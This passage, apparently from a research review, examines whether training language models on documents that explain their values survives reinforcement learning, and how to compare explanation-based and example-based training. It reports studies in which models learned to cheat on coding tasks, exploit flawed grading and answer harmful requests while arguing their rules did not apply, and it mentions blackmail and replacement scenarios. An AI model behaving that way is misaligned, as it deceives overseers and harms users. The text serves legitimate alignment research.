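Kutasov and colleagues found that gains from training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a model from Anthropic's smaller Haiku class. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the other three on the documents first, then gave one the same fine-tuning, trained another on conversations about avoiding harm, and trained the third on conversations about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The three versions trained on the documents kept their lead on tests of agentic misalignment, questions about the constitution and a broader automated assessment.

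OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging result two months earlier. The researchers used three copies of a pretrained model similar in size to o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on about 340M tokens of the stories and articles by Tice and colleagues in which AIs behave well, another on an equal amount in which AIs behave badly, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and question answering.

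On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three copies scored in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues found. On five of seven chat tests, the copies trained on good-AI and bad-AI documents had similar results. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks it can pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

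In the shipping task, Baines and colleagues replaced supervised demonstrations with reinforcement learning. They added the parameter changes from midtraining a base model to the finished version of Gemma 4 26B. They then rewarded the model for correct answers on ambiguous cases, so the reward favoured neither motive. When the model answered without reasoning first, the documents raised charter-following by only 8 points, and models trained with or without the documents mostly chose the cheapest crew. The benefit after supervised training on ambiguous cases had been 20 points according to the paper's full results and 34 according to its main text. When the model could reason first, the benefit was moderate at the start and fell only slightly.

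| Study | Explanatory documents | What reinforcement learning rewarded | Benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution | Avoiding harm | Lasted on all three kinds of test |
| OpenAI | Stories and articles about AIs in general | Correct maths, code and answers | Clear on similar questions, little or none on most other tests |
| Baines and colleagues, no reasoning | The shipping charter | Choices that fit both motives | 8 points |
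| Baines and colleagues, with reasoning | The shipping charter | Choices that fit both motives | Moderate, slightly smaller than before |

#### Why do the results differ?

The rewards are one likely reason. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded behaviour that the constitution also asks for, and even their model without documents improved during reinforcement learning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents. Both results could be right, because OpenAI tested whether the benefit survives without further support, while Anthropic tested whether it adds to training that encourages the same behaviour.

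The documents also differed in subject. Anthropic's described the character of Claude, the assistant that later training would develop, and the principles behind its behaviour. OpenAI's described various fictional AIs in particular situations. A model could learn how AIs in such stories behave without applying this to itself. *Alignment midtraining for animals* gives some support to this explanation, since its documents had a larger effect when they linked compassion to AI assistants than when they left AI out.

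The tests may also explain some of the disagreement. In one of OpenAI's chat tests, a blackmail scenario adapted from the agentic misalignment work, the good-AI documents did help, but the bad-AI documents also led to better behaviour than no documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment, whether the examples are good or bad, may make the subject more salient to the model and help it learn good behaviour later. If so, part of the gain comes from the topic rather than the reasons. Neither study had a control arm trained on irrelevant text, so extra training could also account for some of the gain.

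Weak results after reinforcement learning can have causes other than the loss of an earlier benefit. In OpenAI's experiment, the multiple-choice score of the model trained on good-AI documents stayed roughly constant or fell slightly throughout reinforcement learning. The model's failure on more realistic tests may therefore be due to poor transfer from the documents to unfamiliar situations, as well as to later loss of what it had learned.

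In the shipping task, the difficulty of the charter may explain the loss. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever already earns rewards, and the cheapest crew is easier to find than the one the charter requires. Without written reasoning, choosing the cheapest crew may have been the more reliable way to get the right answer. However, the model without reasoning was also trained for 768 updates and the one with reasoning for only 256, so the amount of training could explain some of the difference. Even with reasoning, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the documents word for word, and then chose the cheapest anyway.

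The result was slightly better for the invented programming language. Reinforcement learning with reasoning raised a 31B model's use of the demonstrated rules above 70%, but its use of the undemonstrated rules levelled off at about 20%. The model had used almost none of the rules at the start, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can bring out some knowledge from documents. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves an existing benefit.

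#### When the reward opposes the explained values

Khursheed and colleagues tested the harder case, in which reinforcement learning rewards a model for breaking its own rules. In one experiment, they rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering one class of harmful requests. Halfway through training, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were about the same. The delay was about as long for a model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm, so the delay did not depend on that rule.

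The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. Their reasoning before 92% of harmful answers included an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. They had kept the rules but learned to interpret them narrowly. Similarly, GLM-4.5-Air could still recite a charter it no longer followed.

Some of the benefit survived outside the rewarded behaviour. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. The models with a constitution learned to cheat on similar tasks, but on short written tasks they exploited flaws in the grading about half as often as the original model. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that values persisted in earlier work, including that of Kutasov and colleagues, because later training did not reward the opposite behaviour.

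Even a large set of documents may not limit the side effects of training on flawed rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 200M tokens of documents that said exploiting flawed rewards is compatible with good values because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. If the model had applied this explanation to itself, learning to exploit rewards should not have made it behave badly elsewhere, but it still did.

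Teaching values through reinforcement learning may make them more durable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a model rewarded for beneficial traits was less affected by later training on bad medical advice than the same model before reinforcement learning, especially on tests outside medicine. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the result may come from the extra training rather than the traits it rewarded.

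## How should principle-based and example-based training be compared?

A fair comparison requires training the same models with and without explanations at several sizes and amounts of data, because which method works better can depend on the combination. The table below shows invented results for the assistant in the boiler example. Each cell gives the percentage of unfamiliar test cases in which the assistant keeps the records accurate after training on demonstrations with reasons, the percentage after training on the same demonstrations without reasons, and the difference.

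| Model size | 100 demonstrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 23 − 27 = **−4** | 35 − 45 = **−10** | 50 − 65 = **−15** | 65 − 80 = **−15** |
| 10B | 45 − 35 = **+10** | 60 − 55 = **+5** | 73 − 73 = **0** | 83 − 86 = **−3** |
| 100B | 69 − 45 = **+24** | 80 − 65 = **+15** | 88 − 80 = **+8** | 93 − 90 = **+3** |

Suppose three research teams each test one combination of model size and number of demonstrations. The first uses a 1B model and 10,000 demonstrations and finds that reasons lower the score by 15 points. The second uses a 10B model and 10,000 demonstrations and finds no difference. The third uses a 100B model and 1,000 demonstrations and finds a gain of 15 points. All three results are correct, but a reviewer who averages them gets zero, which is right for only one of the twelve combinations.

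### How often does the better method change?

In older kinds of machine learning, the learning curves of two methods often cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of two standard classifiers whose curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. The simpler classifier was better with few examples and the more complex one with many. Viering and Loog also mention work suggesting that curves do not cross, including a claim specific to deep learning, so crossings may be rarer for language models.

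Some experiments on reasoning traces have found that which training data works better depends on model size. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, for example, the smallest models did at least as well on general multiple-choice questions when trained on ordinary answers as when trained on reasoning traces, while larger models did better with the traces.

The evidence that the winning method changes is weaker for values. In the main grid of Baines and colleagues, the benefit of the charter documents ranged from −3 to +53 points, and the few negative results were small enough to be chance. Li and colleagues found that documents helped at every number of demonstrations they tried. In value training, curves are therefore useful less for showing where the winner changes than for showing how large the benefit is, which determines whether explanations are worth writing.

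### Which versions of the model to train

A full comparison needs four arms at each model size and amount of data:

| Arm | Documents before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | None | Demonstrations |
| Demonstrations with reasons | None | The same demonstrations, each with a reason |
| Principle documents | Text that states and explains the principles | Demonstrations |
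| Irrelevant documents | The same amount of unrelated text | Demonstrations |

The difference between the arm trained on principle documents and the arm trained on irrelevant documents is the benefit of the principle documents, with the effect of extra training removed. This still includes the benefit of learning the rules. To measure the benefit of the reasons alone, researchers would replace the irrelevant documents with equally long ones that state the rules in detail without explaining them, much as Li and colleagues did with their three specs.

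The difference between the first two arms measures the benefit of attaching reasons to demonstrations, but only if the actions in both arms are identical. The simplest way to ensure this is to write the explained responses first and then delete the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues instead changed the instructions for generating responses, which altered the agents' actions as well as their reasons.

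A factorial design includes a separate training run for each combination of the factors being varied. A fifth arm, with principle documents followed by demonstrations with reasons, would show whether one kind of explanation makes the other unnecessary.

A small pilot can catch problems before researchers run the full grid. Baines and colleagues recommend first training a finished chat model on the documents to see whether it can learn the task. They also set the crews' prices so that the control model chose about evenly between the two motives, so the documents could change its choices in either direction. In an early version of their task, the charter did not always determine which crew should get the voyage. In those cases, models picked the cheapest of the remaining crews, so the researchers could not tell the two motives apart.

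### What should the two methods have equal amounts of?

Besides the number of examples or tokens, researchers can match the two methods by the computation used in training or the cost of producing the data. The table keeps the earlier lengths of 20 tokens for a refusal and 80 for a reason, and adds 180 for each request. It compares 1,000 explained demonstrations, on which the invented 10B model scores 60%, with the matching number of unexplained ones:

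| What is equal | Unexplained demonstrations | Score without reasons | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 1,000 | 55% | +5 points |
| Response tokens | 5,000 | 68% | −8 |
| Training computation | 1,400 | 58% | +2 |
| Cost, if a demonstration costs $1 and a reason $0.05 | 1,050 | 55% | +5 |
| Cost, if a demonstration costs $1 and a reason $3 | 4,000 | 66% | −6 |

An explained demonstration takes 1.4 times as much computation as an unexplained one, because the model processes 280 tokens instead of 200. This ratio is smaller than the ratio of response tokens because the model also has to process the request, which it is not trained to predict.

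Matching by number of examples suits a developer who already has demonstrations and is deciding whether to add reasons, while matching by cost suits one who has a budget but no data yet. Reasons are good value if a model can write them cheaply but people must check every action. If experts have to write the reasons, the money may be better spent on more demonstrations. Researchers can report the number of examples, tokens and training updates in each arm so that readers can redo the comparison with their own costs.

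When training includes principle documents, both the amount of document text and the number of demonstrations need to be controlled. Li and colleagues held the documents constant and varied the number of demonstrations, while Baines and colleagues mostly did the reverse, so their curves measure different effects. Whichever amount varies, the other should be the same at every model size.

A comparison that uses equal amounts of data can still be unfair if one method needs more passes through the data. Viering and Loog advise researchers to choose the training settings again at each amount of data, because the best settings can depend strongly on it. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained models on reasoning traces, accuracy levelled off or began to fall once the model could predict nearly every token of its training data. Researchers could stop training each method at that point instead of after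 the same number of passes, although nobody has shown that this rule works for short refusals.

### What a small grid would cost

A comparison with three model sizes, four amounts of data, three arms and three seeds requires 108 runs. Researchers can reduce the arms to three by leaving out the one with neither documents nor reasons. They would then train the model on irrelevant documents before the demonstrations with reasons, so that each explained arm differs from the control in only one way.

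Midtraining comes before the demonstrations, so runs that differ only in the amount of demonstrations can start from the same midtrained model. The grid therefore needs only 18 midtraining runs, one for each combination of three model sizes, two kinds of document and three seeds.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Suppose models with 1B, 10B and 100B parameters train on 41 million tokens of documents, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, mixed with the same amount of general text. With one pass through 100 to 100,000 demonstrations of 280 tokens, the whole grid takes about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. One H100, a chip widely used to train AI, would take about 360 hours at a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Extra passes, tuning and inefficiency could easily multiply that by ten, but many research groups could still afford it.

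Reinforcement learning takes far more compute. One run by Baines and colleagues on a 31B model had 64 steps of about 80 minutes each on eight chips, or roughly 680 chip-hours. A grid of 108 such runs would take about 74,000 chip-hours.

If the supervised grid requires too much computation, researchers should first drop the second and third seeds at the largest size. The 100B model accounts for 90% of the computation, so removing these 24 runs saves 60% of the total. Researchers would then have to assume that results vary between seeds about as much for the largest model as for the smaller ones. Next, they should drop one of the two middle amounts of data. They should keep the control arm. They should also keep the third model size, because two sizes can't show whether a trend is linear.

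### Summarising the grid with a regression

A regression can combine all the runs into a few numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the model behaves well, and let *E* be 1 for training with explanations and 0 without. Size and data enter as logarithms to base 10, counted from the smallest values in the grid: *n* = log(*N* / 1B) and *d* = log(*D* / 100). Each tenfold increase then adds 1 to *n* or *d*. With natural log-odds on the left, the regression is

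log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁*n* + β₂*d* + β₃*E* + β₄(*E* × *n*) + β₅(*E* × *d*)

The opening table comes from this formula, with these values:

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | −1.0 | Log-odds for a 1B model with 100 unexplained demonstrations (27%) |
| β₁ | 0.4 | Gain from a model ten times as large, without explanations |
| β₂ | 0.8 | Gain from ten times as many demonstrations, without explanations |
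| β₃ | −0.2 | Benefit of explanations for a 1B model with 100 demonstrations |
| β₄ | 0.6 | Change in the benefit when the model is ten times as large |
| β₅ | −0.2 | Change in the benefit when there are ten times as many demonstrations |

The benefit of explanations, in log-odds, is β₃ + β₄*n* + β₅*d*, or −0.2 + 0.6*n* − 0.2*d*. It is zero at about 2B parameters with 100 demonstrations, 5B with 1,000, 10B with 10,000 and 22B with 100,000. Explanations help models larger than these and harm smaller ones.

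The coefficient β₃ means little on its own, because it depends on where *n* and *d* are set to zero. If the regression used log *N* and log *D* directly, β₃ would be −5.2, the predicted benefit for a model with one parameter trained on one demonstration. A report that quoted only this number would wrongly suggest that explanations do great harm.

The regression should treat each training run as one observation. In Baines and colleagues' grid, scores varied far more from chance in training than from sampling error, so treating each model's 3,000 answers as independent evidence about the method would make chance differences look significant. The analysis also has to account for the relatedness of runs that share a midtrained model.

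#### When straight lines mislead

The formula assumes that the benefit in log-odds changes by the same amount with every tenfold increase. Baines and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern. At 50 million tokens, the charter documents multiplied the odds by 1.4 at 4B, 7 at 12B and 5 at 27B. A straight line fitted to these points implies that the multiplier grows about fivefold with each tenfold increase in model size.

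A benefit that peaks at a middle size could cause the opposite error, with a flat line and β₄ near zero even though size mattered a great deal. Learning curves that level off cause a similar problem with the amount of data. The formula also needs another term, *E* × *n* × *d*, to test whether extra data matters more for small models, as it seemed to for long reasoning traces.

Plotting every run next to the fitted lines exposes most of these problems. Viering and Loog also recommend leaving some points of a learning curve out of the fit and checking whether the fitted curve predicts them. Researchers could fit the regression to the 1B and 10B models and use it to predict the 100B results. A large error would mean the formula is unreliable for predicting the results of even larger models.

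### Estimating the data-equivalence factor

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) gives a way to measure the horizontal distance between two learning curves, which the data-equivalence factor depends on. Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned a 355M-parameter model to classify text, with and without a short phrase describing the task, and plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, starting at 10. Over the range of accuracies that both curves reached, they divided the area between the curves by the height of that range to get the average number of examples the phrase was worth. This was about 3,500 on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and −424 on a task about word meanings, where the phrase hurt performance.

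In the invented 100B row, both curves cover scores from 69% to 90%. Interpolating between the cells on a logarithmic scale gives:

| Score | Demonstrations with reasons | Without reasons | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 100 | about 1,850 | 18 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 90% | about 25,000 | 100,000 | 4 |

The average ratio across the range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 10. Le Scao and Rush's original method gives an advantage of about 25,000 demonstrations. This difference is less informative here because 87% of the area comes from scores above 80%, where the curves are flattest and each extra point takes the most data. A ratio is a better summary than a difference when the amounts of data span a thousandfold range.

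The regression gives the factor as 10^(b/β₂), where b is the benefit in log-odds. For the 100B model with 1,000 demonstrations, b and β₂ are both 0.8, so the factor is 10.

The factor can't be measured at every point. With 100,000 explained demonstrations, the 100B model scores 93%, which it never reaches in the table without reasons. An experimenter could report only that the factor is greater than 1. The formula used to generate the table gives a factor of about 3, but a real experiment would have no data in that range to check it.

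An average can also hide a reversal. In the 10B row, the factor falls from about 3 with 100 demonstrations to 0.6 with 100,000. Le Scao and Rush subtract any area where the other method is ahead, so gains and losses partly cancel. Viering and Loog warn that single-number summaries cannot describe curves that cross. Researchers should therefore report the factor with the amount of data at which it applies.

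The comparison also needs a margin of error. Le Scao and Rush trained four models for each method at each amount of data, then recalculated the advantage with one run of each method left out. On one task, the advantage was 288 examples, give or take 242. Each point on their curves is the best score reached with that amount of data or less, so the curves can never fall. This would be risky for value training, where more data sometimes makes a model worse. Plotting the average with all the individual runs would show these declines.

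### Percentage points, log-odds and tests at their limits

Equal differences in percentage points can represent very different changes. With 50 million tokens of charter documents and ambiguous demonstrations, Baines and colleagues' 4B model followed the charter in 12% of cases, compared with 9% for the control. With 5 million tokens and demonstrations that all clearly favoured the charter, the 12B model scored 98% and its control 95%. Both differences are 3 points, but the odds of following the charter were 1.4 times the control's for the 4B model and 2.6 times for the 12B model, where the documents cut the failure rate from 5% to 2%.

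The measurement scale also affects whether a benefit seems to vanish. In the invented 100B row, the benefit falls from 24 percentage points to 3 as demonstrations accumulate, a loss of seven eighths. In log-odds, it falls from 1.0 to 0.4, a loss of three fifths. Percentage points measure how many more cases will go well, while log-odds make it easier to compare models that start from different scores. Switching from points to log-odds can also change the size or even the sign of the interaction contrast used in the cheese experiment.

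Log-odds are unreliable near 0% and 100%, where they magnify small differences due to chance. If the 12B model had scored 97% instead of 98%, the factor of 2.6 would have been 1.7. At exactly 100%, the log-odds are infinite. A model with no failures in 300 test cases could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, so researchers should report that limit and give both arms a harder test. Both arms also need a different test if they score at the level of guessing, since the models may have learned something that the current test cannot detect.

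### Can the metric create a threshold?

When a benefit appears suddenly at some model size, the suddenness may come from how researchers score the test. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) examined abilities that seemed to be absent in small models and to appear abruptly in large ones. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of these apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing measures. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right option first. When the researchers scored arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that small models got some answers fully right.

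All-or-nothing scoring could make explanations seem to work only in large models. Suppose a task has five steps, the assistant must get all of them right, and explanations add 10 percentage points to the reliability of each step at every model size:

| Model | Each step right, without → with | All five right, without → with | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% → 70% | 8% → 17% | 9 points |
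| Large | 85% → 95% | 44% → 77% | 33 points |

Scoring each step as well as the whole task would reveal this. The same concern applies to the charter task, because choosing the right crew can require several comparisons in sequence.

Smoother measures are a useful check on a threshold, but later work found that they don't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the right answer, and still found that performance began to rise sharply at a particular point in pretraining. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that jumps remain on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation.

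#### Thresholds that depend on the seed

Chance in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset some of a model's upper layers at random, trained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the 0.5B models split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5B models did so with only 10%. The two groups also appeared on a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

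Explanations might work in the same way, by making a training run more likely to succeed. Suppose 70% of runs with explanations learn the intended principle, and 30% of runs without them do. A researcher who trains one model of each kind would then see a large benefit 49% of the time, no difference 42% of the time and a large loss 9% of the time. Three teams could disagree even if they used the same model size and amount of data.

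Three seeds are too few to estimate those proportions well. If half of all runs succeed, three runs will all have the same outcome a quarter of the time. Researchers should plot every run rather than only the average, and add seeds where the runs form separate groups. Resetting layers probably increases variation between runs, so models that start from the same complete set of parameters may differ less than Zhao and colleagues' models did.

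### Why results from different laboratories cannot be ranked

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* reports an improvement on 44 of 53 tests, with an average gain of 9.1 points. The training used conversations about difficult situations in fields such as health, law and engineering, and rewarded 15 traits, including honesty and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning. The comparison model was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on ordinary tasks.

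Next to the gains that Kutasov and colleagues and Li and colleagues reported, 9.1 points looks small:

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added training | Rewards for beneficial traits | 3 million tokens of advice conversations | 41 million tokens of documents |
| Compared with | Ordinary reinforcement learning | The same model before training | Demonstrations only |
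| Starting model | An OpenAI model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Test | 53 varied tests | Three scenarios | An email agent that may be replaced |
| Improvement | 9.1 points | 21 points (22% to 1% harm) | 43 points (48% to 5%) |

The last row is not enough to rank the methods, because every other row differs too. The average over 53 tests includes some on which the model already did well, while the agentic misalignment tests target a known weakness. Kutasov and colleagues' figure includes any effect of further training in itself, which OpenAI's comparison removes. The 28-fold reduction in data comes from a single laboratory, but even there the datasets compared differ in several ways.

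Laboratories may also differ in how much credit they give a model for refusing. On the alignment tests, OpenAI's trained model refused or partly refused in 23.9% of responses, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. Refusals do not explain the whole gain, since the trained model was still better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where both models answered.

The result also doesn't show whether explanations help. The model learned from rewards for its own responses and, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, had no synthetic document fine-tuning beforehand. Its training was therefore neither principle-based nor example-based in the sense used here. OpenAI's curves cover the course of training with only one amount of trait data, so they don't show how the gain would change with other amounts.

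OpenAI's experiment includes a control that other researchers could copy. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly with rewards for the traits, and none did with rewards for helpfulness, so the conversations alone were not enough to produce the improvement. An equivalent control for explanations would keep the conversations and remove only the reasons.

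Laboratories could make their results comparable without sharing their best models. Each could train the same open model with its own method, using the same demonstrations and the same test, and publish the result alongside those from its own models. This would show how the methods differ for at least one combination of model and data.

### When is one comparison enough?

Developers can run this kind of grid without pretraining a frontier model a dozen times, because midtraining and fine-tuning start from a saved base model and can be repeated for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. In early experiments, Baines and colleagues also found that adding the parameter changes from midtraining to a finished chat model worked well as a substitute for the full process. If even this is too expensive at the largest size, a developer can plot full curves for smaller models in the same family,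 then train the largest model once with explanations and once without to test whether the curves predicted the result.

The prediction could fail because results from small models can be misleading. Researchers who tested only the 4B model would have concluded that the charter documents do nothing. This is less of a problem for a curve across model sizes than for a single comparison on a small model, because the curve would at least show that the benefit changes with size. Researchers also need to tune the method at each size, which O'Brien and colleagues did only at 120B. And if models start to use explanations differently above the largest size tested, a curve from smaller models won't show it.

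A developer who cares only about one model and one dataset can choose between two ways of training that model using a single comparison, provided it includes a suitable control and several seeds. One comparison can also be used to show that a method can work at all, to check someone else's result under the same conditions, or to disprove a general claim, such as that explanations always help.

A comparison using one model and one amount of data cannot support advice to developers with other models or more data. Even a developer who cares about only one model will often collect more demonstrations later. Also training on half of the current data, with and without explanations, would increase the cost of the fine-tuning runs by about half. If the benefit of explanations is much smaller with all the data than with half, the developer should check whether they still help before paying for more.
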